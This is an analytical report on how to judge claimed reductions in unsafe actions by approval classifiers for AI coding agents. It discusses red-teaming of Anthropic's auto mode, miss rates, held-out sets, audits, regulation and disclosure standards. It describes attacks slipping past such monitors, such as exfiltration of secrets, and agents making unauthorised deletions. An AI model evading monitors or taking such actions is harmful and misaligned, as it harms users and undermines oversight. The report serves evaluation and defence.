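Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran fixed benchmarks including MonitoringBench, and did "dynamic" red-teaming, in which the testers, not the agent, chose the harmful steps. Anthropic's published figures cover attacks inserted into real sessions, drawn from three datasets on broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats.

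After Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public and what state it was in, along with rules for handling data. The miss rate across the shared and held-out sets then fell from 12% to 7%. On the held-out set, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

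The held-out set guards against a classifier that has only memorised the shared attacks. But how much the classifier improved on unseen attacks depends on how many it missed to begin with:

new miss rate = 0.5 × old miss rate + 0.02 × (1 − old miss rate)

If the old version missed 30% of attacks, the new one would miss about 16%, and an old miss rate of 12% would fall to about 8%. At an old miss rate of 3.8%, both versions would miss the same share of attacks, and below that the new version would miss more.

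Anthropic did not publish the miss rate on the held-out set alone, and the combined 12% and 7% can't be used to work it out. Here are two invented ways to divide 1,000 attacks that both fit the published figures:

| | Attacks | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Equal sets** | | | |
| Shared | 500 | 60 | 31 |
| Held-out | 500 | 60 | 39 |
| **Small shared set, all missed at first** | | | |
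| Shared | 80 | 80 | 32 |
| Held-out | 920 | 40 | 38 |

In both versions, total misses fall from 120 to 70, but misses on the held-out set fall by 35% with equal sets and by only 5% with the small shared set. The small shared set is plausible because Anthropic says Apollo shared successful attacks, which the classifier must have missed. It is less clear whether the "shared set" in the combined figure contained only those attacks.

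Chance could also account for some of the changes, because a classifier can give different answers to the same case. If an unchanged classifier were tested twice, the number of attacks it newly caught would, on average, equal the number it newly missed. With the small shared set, the classifier newly catches 20 held-out attacks and newly misses 18, which is about what we would expect without any improvement. With equal sets, it newly catches 30 and newly misses 9, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The re-test is therefore good evidence of a general improvement only if the old version missed a substantial share of the held-out attacks. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the counts for each set, without revealing the attacks.

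It would also need to publish the false-block rate from before and after the changes. A classifier that became stricter about every action would also catch new attacks, but it would block more legitimate work. The 2% it newly missed suggests that this classifier did not simply become stricter about everything, and better information about a repository could well make its decisions more accurate. Running it on a held-out set of harmless actions would test that directly.

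Apollo's own post gives no miss rates, but it describes a problem with counting them. A monitor can step in when the agent introduces a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Suppose the classifier lets the agent write a script that uploads secrets, then blocks the command to run it. One grader would record a miss at the first step, while another would record a catch for the whole attack. Anthropic does not say which counting rule produced the 12% and 7%.

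Neither company's post gives auto mode's score on MonitoringBench. OpenAI reported that Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful sessions on the hard version of that benchmark. If Apollo used the same cases and counting rule, auto mode's unpublished score would allow a more direct comparison of the two products than their launch figures do.

Apollo hopes to run more of these campaigns for AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. But it is also building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents described in Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, so it could benefit if people thought the built-in checks were inadequate. Apollo discloses both plans. It also proposes to repeat its campaigns when a company releases a new monitor, which would help with outdated scores.

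### What each kind of tester can find

The main advantage of a commissioned test, as the Apollo pilot shows, is that the company cooperates. The tester can explain a failure to the people who built the safeguard, wait for a fix and test again. This makes commissioned tests a good way to find weaknesses that can be fixed before anyone exploits them, and to check whether the fixes work on new cases. But commissioned testers can't easily expose a result that the company doesn't want published, unless their contract lets them.

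Academic researchers who test a product without being asked usually have only a customer's access. Ji and colleagues could give auto mode ambiguous requests in shared systems and see what it allowed, but they couldn't see Anthropic's real traffic or its internal tests. They could, however, choose conditions the company had not reported on and publish a damaging result without permission. That makes unsolicited tests especially good at finding differences between a company's tests and its customers' work. Independent security researchers have the same freedom. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one of them, Johann Rehberger, published a working attack on auto mode less than three weeks after Anthropic reported none.

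These testers are independent of the company but have interests of their own. Striking failures are easier to publish than routine successes, and some researchers are promoting their own safeguard, as Wu and colleagues were. Failures are therefore probably overrepresented in this literature, as successes are in product announcements.

Government institutes can have specialist staff and more access than ordinary users, and they do not need to sell testing services. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which the institute's researchers look for vulnerabilities and help strengthen safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, some collaborations with government institutes have included access to a model's reasoning and internal documents. An institute that works with several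 companies is well placed to find attacks that need specialist skill and to notice the same weakness in different products. But companies can refuse access, and governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts.

A government can also hold test data that no company has seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data, with common measures and scoring. This could catch a product that does well only on cases its maker chose. The programme is for AI models in general, so someone would still have to build a hidden test for approval checks, including the user messages and repository details those checks rely on.

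Official guidance has a similar gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide gives sound advice on checking automated graders against human judgments, but it doesn't cover tests of safeguards, of agents or of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test of auto mode could involve all three.

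An auditor examines the company as well as the product. With access to internal records and staff, an auditor can find out how many tests the company ran, whether it changed a definition after seeing the results, and which cases it dropped. Outside testers can't learn these things from the product alone. An auditor could reread the 52 actions behind Anthropic's 17% miss rate and ask how employees' reports became test cases. For OpenAI's recall figures, the auditor could check whether researchers relabelled blocked cases as carefully as missed ones.

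Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in the full sense they describe. They counted the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at this level might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that one at the next level might cost $1 million or more. Ji and colleagues' auto mode run cost $16.09, excluding the researchers' time. An audit of a single claim about a coding agent ought to cost much less than an audit of a whole company, but there is no established price.

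Audits can also fail. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after auditors had passed their accounts. They also describe a persistent gap between what the public thinks a financial audit guarantees and what auditors set out to check. Several contributors to their proposal work for organisations that test AI, including Apollo and METR, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but their comparison with finance is still useful because it includes audits that failed.

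### Do outsiders test the wrong thing?

A company can reasonably object that outsiders don't know how people use its product and so test cases that rarely occur. Ji and colleagues' tasks, for example, were far riskier than an ordinary day's work. Outsiders may also test something other than the product. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025 through the developer API and warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

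The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts". That qualifier leaves room for this objection, because the Forum's members can argue about which contexts are appropriate.

Outside testers with no access to real traffic can't say how often customers will meet a failure. But their tests can show that a failure is possible, or that it is much more common in one kind of task than another, even if the test cases aren't typical. Company tests are often artificial too. OpenAI used synthetic cases for its safety scores, and Anthropic showed its paid testers dangerous commands that no agent had proposed.

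Outsiders also lack context partly because companies withhold it. An outside tester could measure the check's miss rate for each kind of task, while the company published how often its agent attempts something unsafe in each. Readers need both figures to estimate how many unsafe actions get through, and could be misled by either one alone. If the agent attempted an unsafe deletion of shared files in 5 of every 100,000 sessions and the check missed 80% of those attempts, about 4 deletions would go through per 100,000 sessions.

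A company could also give its private cases to an outside tester. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal posted online in 2026, suggests that independent organisations run companies' internal tests on a wider range of models while keeping the tests private. A trusted tester could run Auto-review on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions and auto mode on OpenAI's synthetic ones. The two reviewers use different information, so the tester would have to give each the context it normally gets. The results would be far more informative than a comparison of Anthropic's 17% with OpenAI's 90.3%, because each product would be tested on cases its maker did not choose.

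Realism also depends on which users the test is meant to represent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends stating whether a test concerns typical, specialist or malicious users. An operations engineer could then take Ji and colleagues' result seriously, while someone building a personal website could give it less weight.

### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

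Most of the new AI safety laws concern disasters rather than everyday coding mistakes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

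SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An unsupported claim that a model can't carry out a devastating cyberattack could therefore break the law, but this provision doesn't cover an inflated claim that a coding agent rarely deletes colleagues' branches. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets severe harm from frontier models.

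California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, which could include coding agents if the certification standards covered them. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. The register would help customers find an auditor but would not oblige companies to hire one.

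The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on the quality of tests. Companies can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company testing an approval check would have to show that the check caused the measured difference, that the result applies outside the test, and that someone else could get the same result. These are good requirements for any claim about a coding agent. But the chapter covers systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, so it would not normally apply to a claimed reduction in overeager deletions. It also calls for "appropriate" access for outside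 evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable. An embedded evaluator with access to test logs could check the figures for auto mode or Auto-review, but only if the company's terms cover ordinary product claims as well as the most severe risks.

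In the United States, the general ban on deceptive advertising is probably the more relevant law for everyday claims. It applies to a statement such as "catches 89% of dangerous commands" even if the harm is small, and it requires the company to have a reasonable basis for the statement. It does not normally require the company to hire an outside tester or show customers the data.

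## What reports should disclose, and when to accept a claimed reduction

Voluntary reporting standards are the nearest guides to what a company should publish about its safeguard, since advertising law doesn't list this. Researchers wrote most of them for tests of what a model can do, such as answering biology questions or fixing bugs, so they only partly fit a claim about an approval check.

### What the existing standards require

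The most detailed reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. For each test, the company must give the number of items, an example with an answer, the model version, the active safeguards and a margin of error. If a model graded the answers, the company must say whether anyone checked its grades against people's. It must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. All of this has to appear in one document, so a figure that readers must look up elsewhere earns no credit.

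In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (the grader records a success only when there was one) and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

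One of those flaws rewarded doing nothing, which would be an even bigger problem in a safety test. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

Another checklist item, well suited to coding agents, is that a grader inspecting a system's final state should also check the parts the task did not concern. Otherwise, it might confirm that the agent deleted the old branches but miss that it also deleted a colleague's branch.

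*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model to make reports easier to compare. The proposal's most useful feature is a process for disputing results, in which the developer names the team that must respond, publishes deadlines and corrects confirmed errors. The sample card for the open model OLMo 2 lists a safety result of 80.6 with no metric, so the score means little by itself.

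*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) relies less on companies filling in forms. Its software gathers published results and flags missing settings, scores that only one party has reported, and scores that differ between sources.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the US draft guide AI 800-2 for comment in January 2026. The guide covers choosing an automated benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Its reporting practices are to state the uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item, release transcripts and qualify claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports these practices and adds two that matter for agents, running each task several times and reporting how severe the failures were. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a separate draft from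 August 2026, describes a general method for designing custom tests, including tests of agents.

### How much companies report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one company supplied at least part of the information for 16 of the 23 criteria. No company gave an example question, full details of how it drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

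Individual tests met fewer criteria than that combined total. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available, so others were probably worse.

Their comparison also found a test that hid a real difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one answer. On a harder version that required every correct answer, the test's designers measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Similarly, a company that tested two approval checks only on blatant attacks could find no difference between them even if one was better.

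Ghosh and colleagues audited about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need, such as the prompt template. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, so there is good reason not to rely on a single party's score. The audit covers benchmarks of all kinds, so these percentages don't show how well companies report on safeguards specifically.

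A company can also publish many results that don't support its conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For example, OpenAI concluded that o3 fell short of its high-risk threshold for biology, although o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests it reported. OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have led to a different one. Stein-Perlman also argues that weak testing makes models look less capable than they are. One Google DeepMind score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

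His examples concern dangerous abilities, and he calls the ones about weak testing cherry-picked. But both problems can also affect a safeguard claim. A company can publish a miss rate without saying what rate would have been too high. If its testers try each attack once, they will find fewer weaknesses than an attacker who tries ten times.

### What a safeguard claim needs beyond these standards

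The closest thing to a standard for safeguards is GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It recommends that companies report how often a safeguard blocks harmless prompts, how easily users can bypass it, and how it performs in each major version of the service. More general guides, such as the one from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government bodies, tend to leave safeguards out.

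For a coding agent, these standards leave five gaps:

| A safeguard claim needs | Nearest item in a standard | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An arm without the safeguard | STREAM: results at different safeguard levels, or a statement that there are none | A duty to run that arm |
| Attempted and completed actions | Agentic Benchmark Checklist: inspection of the final state | Attempts that the check stopped |
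| Permission settings | STREAM: active safeguards; GovAI: each major configuration | Sandbox limits, pre-approved commands and the mode that actually ran |
| False blocks | GovAI: blocks of harmless prompts | Blocks of acceptable actions partway through a task |
| Task performance | STREAM: number of items the model refused | Whether the agent still finishes ordinary work |

The most serious gap is a missing comparison arm. Under STREAM, a company that ran no tests under alternative conditions can get full credit on that criterion by explaining why. This is reasonable for a test of what a model knows, because the score can be interpreted without a second arm. But a claimed reduction compares two rates, so a company that has only one of them has no reduction to report.

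### Fixing the plan before the test

Pre-registration means recording how to run a test and interpret its results before anyone sees those results. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit for a conclusion only if the company says what would have changed the conclusion and whether it registered those criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

Claims about safeguards should require pre-registration, because a company can change the reported percentage in many ways after seeing the data. It can count attempts or completed actions, runs or scenarios, and all harm or only serious harm. It can also choose when to stop. Suppose a company tests a useless safeguard in five equal batches and checks for a significant difference after each one, using the usual 5% threshold. The chance that at least one check will show an effect, good or bad, is about 14%. The company can avoid this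 increase by fixing the number of runs in advance and checking only at the end, or by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

The plan should name the main measure, the tasks, the number of runs, the rules for excluding runs and the result that would count against the claim. It can describe the categories of attack without revealing the attacks themselves. A company may need to depart from the plan, for instance if a script fails as Dhuri's did, but it should list each change and the reason for it.

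### A minimum disclosure list

This list combines the most relevant items from the standards with the missing ones. Ten of the twelve need no release of private data.

| | What to disclose | Why | Private data? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, harness and safeguard versions, permission settings and test dates | A result for one setup may not hold for another. | No |
| 2 | What the other arm was, and how the company assigned runs to each arm | The same check can look excellent beside no check and poor beside a careful reviewer. | No |
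| 3 | Where the tasks came from, the mix, and whether developers had used them | Miss rates vary by task, and a check may do better on cases its developers have seen. | No |
| 4 | The definition of an unsafe action, with results by severity | A check could stop many trivial actions and miss the few that destroy something. | No |
| 5 | For each arm, the number of tasks, runs, unsafe attempts, completed unsafe actions and unlabelled runs | Readers need the counts to work out the margin of error and the worst case. | No |
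| 6 | Who or what graded the runs, with error rates for each arm | A grader that errs more in one arm can create a false difference. | No |
| 7 | False blocks, and tasks finished in each arm | An agent can cause less harm simply by doing less work. | No |
| 8 | The registered plan and any changes to it | Readers can see whether the company chose its measure after seeing the results. | No |
| 9 | All other tests of the same safeguard, including abandoned ones | One good result means less if four others were bad. | No |
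| 10 | A typical case from each category, with its label | An example makes it easier to see how the company applied its definition. | Some, redacted |
| 11 | What an outside tester checked, who paid and who could publish | Readers can tell which figures rest only on the company's word. | Yes, seen only by the tester |
| 12 | How to dispute the result, and when the company will retest | Outsiders find errors, and products change. | No |

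Companies shouldn't have commercial objections to disclosing item 5 when the figures come from a test, because readers can't work out how many customers a company has from the number of test runs.

If a company will disclose only three items, the most useful to readers would be the comparison, the counts, and the amount of work blocked or left unfinished. Readers could then calculate the size of the reduction, judge whether it could be luck, and see how much work it disrupted.

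### The objection that checklists are costly and easy to satisfy on paper

Companies have good reason to be wary of another form to fill in. Ghosh and colleagues say that checklists take a lot of mental effort, duplicate work across teams and have not been widely adopted. A small developer may have nobody to complete them.

A company can also score well on a disclosure checklist by describing a bad test in detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to search for public documentation on 50 AI models and label each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Some leading companies, including Anthropic, scored about 80%, but the method doesn't assess whether the documented information is sound.

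The objection that disclosure takes too much work is weaker for this list than for most. A company that has calculated an 80% reduction must already know what it compared, what it counted and how many cases it had. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria could be met in a few sentences.

Without running a second arm and checking the grader, a company doesn't know whether its safeguard works. Both steps add cost, but the computing need not be expensive. 1,000 runs in each of two arms would cost about $250 in total at the price per prompt of Ji and colleagues' auto mode run, excluding the cost of checking the labels. A developer that can't afford this can make a smaller claim that needs no second arm, such as "blocked 45 of 50 test commands".

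Specific questions are harder to answer vaguely. A company can answer "How did you test the safeguard?" with "extensively", but it has to answer "How many runs had no label?" with a number. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with concrete ones for this reason. They also acknowledge that a company can meet every STREAM criterion with a badly flawed test. Readers should therefore use a completed list to help judge the claim, rather than add up its items into a score.

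### An invented claim: "80% fewer unsafe actions"

Suppose a company says its approval check led to "80% fewer unsafe actions" but releases no data. Readers don't know whether the figure refers to attempted or completed actions, or what the company compared the check with. If the company ran the same number of tests with and without the check, the figure could come from as few as five unsafe actions without it and one with it. The claim could be true, but the company hasn't shown that it is.

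The company then discloses that it ran 1,000 tasks once in each arm. There were 5 unsafe runs without the check and 1 with it. The percentage is correct, but it depends on only six unsafe runs. If the check did nothing, each of the six would be equally likely to fall in either arm. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would be:

2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 0.22

Fisher's exact test gives about the same result. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a 99.6% reduction to a 79% increase, so the data still don't establish the claimed reduction. Publishing the counts has made the claim look weaker, but the company deserves credit for publishing them, because readers can't tell whether a rival that reports only "80%" has the same problem.

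Detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.1% takes about 2,900 runs per arm by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, and an exact test needs somewhat more. The company registers a plan for a new test with 5,000 tasks, again run once in each arm, which would cost about $1,300 at Ji and colleagues' price. This time there are 25 unsafe runs without the check and 5 with it. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 10,000, and the interval for the reduction is 47% to 94%. Chance is no longer a good explanation for the reduction, but something other than the check could still have caused it.

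**Comparison.** If the arm without the check used an older model, the newer model in the other arm could account for the whole difference, and the claim would still not be shown. If both arms used the same model, harness, sandbox and permission settings, and commands ran without approval in the arm without the check, the result applies to users who would otherwise have no approval step. It doesn't show that the check is better than a person approving commands.

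The agent finished 88% of tasks without the check and 86% with it, so it didn't become safer mainly by abandoning tasks.

The company says that a model graded every run, and that people reread 500 of the runs it had labelled safe in each arm and found none unsafe. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the runs labelled safe could still be unsafe. That would be about 30 missed runs in each arm, more than the 25 unsafe runs the grader found in the arm without the check. If most of the missed runs were in the arm with the check, the reduction would disappear.

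Rereading thousands more runs would help, but a program can detect some kinds of harm with less work. The company uses one to compare every file, branch and database record with a copy made before the run. The program confirms that all 30 flagged runs involved an unauthorised deletion or overwrite, and it finds no others. The evidence is now strong for that kind of damage, but it doesn't cover leaked passwords, because copying a password to an outside server may leave every file unchanged.

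**Tasks.** The company next breaks the results down by type of work:

| Type of work | Runs per arm | Unsafe without the check | Unsafe with the check | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User's own repository | 4,500 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Shared systems | 500 | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| All tasks | 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 80% |

The 80% figure doesn't describe either type of work, so readers should judge the claimed reduction by how they would use the agent. A developer who uses it only in their own repository can accept that it greatly reduces deletions and overwrites, because the interval for the 95% figure starts at 69%. An engineer who works on shared systems can't accept any claimed reduction, because a difference between five and four could easily be luck.

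**Outside testing.** An independent tester writes 5,000 new repository tasks, keeps them from the company and has the right to publish whatever it finds. It counts 22 unsafe runs without the check and 6 with it, a reduction of 73% (interval 31% to 91%). This is smaller than the company's 95%, perhaps because the company's tasks happened to suit its check, but the intervals overlap. A reader can now accept that the check prevents most such damage in repositories without trusting the company's choice of tasks, though the exact percentage is still uncertain.

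If the tester had instead counted 24 and 23 unsafe runs, the data would rule out a reduction of more than about half, which would contradict the claim for this kind of work. Counts of 3 and 2 would not contradict it, because so few unsafe runs are compatible with almost any effect.

### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Accepted | A fair comparison, enough cases and sound grading support the claim as worded, and an outside tester has found a similar effect on tasks the company did not choose. |
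| Accepted for stated conditions | The evidence supports a narrower claim, limited to particular versions, settings, tasks or comparisons. |
| Not shown | Key information is missing, or the evidence is also compatible with no effect. |
| Contradicted | Good evidence conflicts with the claim under conditions that the claim covers. |

A safeguard may still work even if the verdict is "not shown". A team might sensibly turn on a free check that seldom interrupts anyone, even if its maker has never shown that it works. But it would be a mistake to give the agent more freedom because that check is on.

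Whether a result contradicts a company's claim depends on how the claim is worded. If the check did not reduce unsafe actions on shared systems, that would contradict a claim of "80% fewer unsafe actions on any task" but not a claim of "95% fewer deletions in the user's own repository". A company that states its conditions is harder to refute, which is fair because it has claimed less.

### More evidence for more serious harm

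Readers should require more evidence when a mistake would do more damage. GovAI similarly proposes that safeguard requirements for biological misuse become stricter as models become more useful to an attacker. The Princeton researchers say an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. An approval check takes over decisions that a person would otherwise make, so it should meet the stricter requirement for an agent that acts alone.

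If the agent can only damage files that the user could restore in a minute, a fair comparison using the company's own counts is probably enough. If it could destroy a colleague's work or expose a password, readers should also look for held-out tasks, a well-tested grader and, where attackers are a concern, attacks tuned to the current version. If it can reach production data, they should look for an outside test in the settings they plan to use, repeated after each major update.

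When the possible harm is serious, the number of unsafe actions that remain matters more than the percentage reduction. In the invented company's larger test, the check did cut unsafe runs by 80%, but 5 of 5,000 runs were still unsafe. At that rate, a customer with 100,000 similar sessions a year would expect about 100 unsafe ones.

If that customer could tolerate only one a year, the rate could be no more than 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 independent runs with no unsafe action. At Ji and colleagues' price, the runs would cost only about $38,000, but someone would also have to write 300,000 realistic tasks and find a grader that almost never missed an unsafe action. A new version of the model might require another test. For harm this serious, it is safer to keep the data and credentials out of the agent's reach than to rely on a measured rate.
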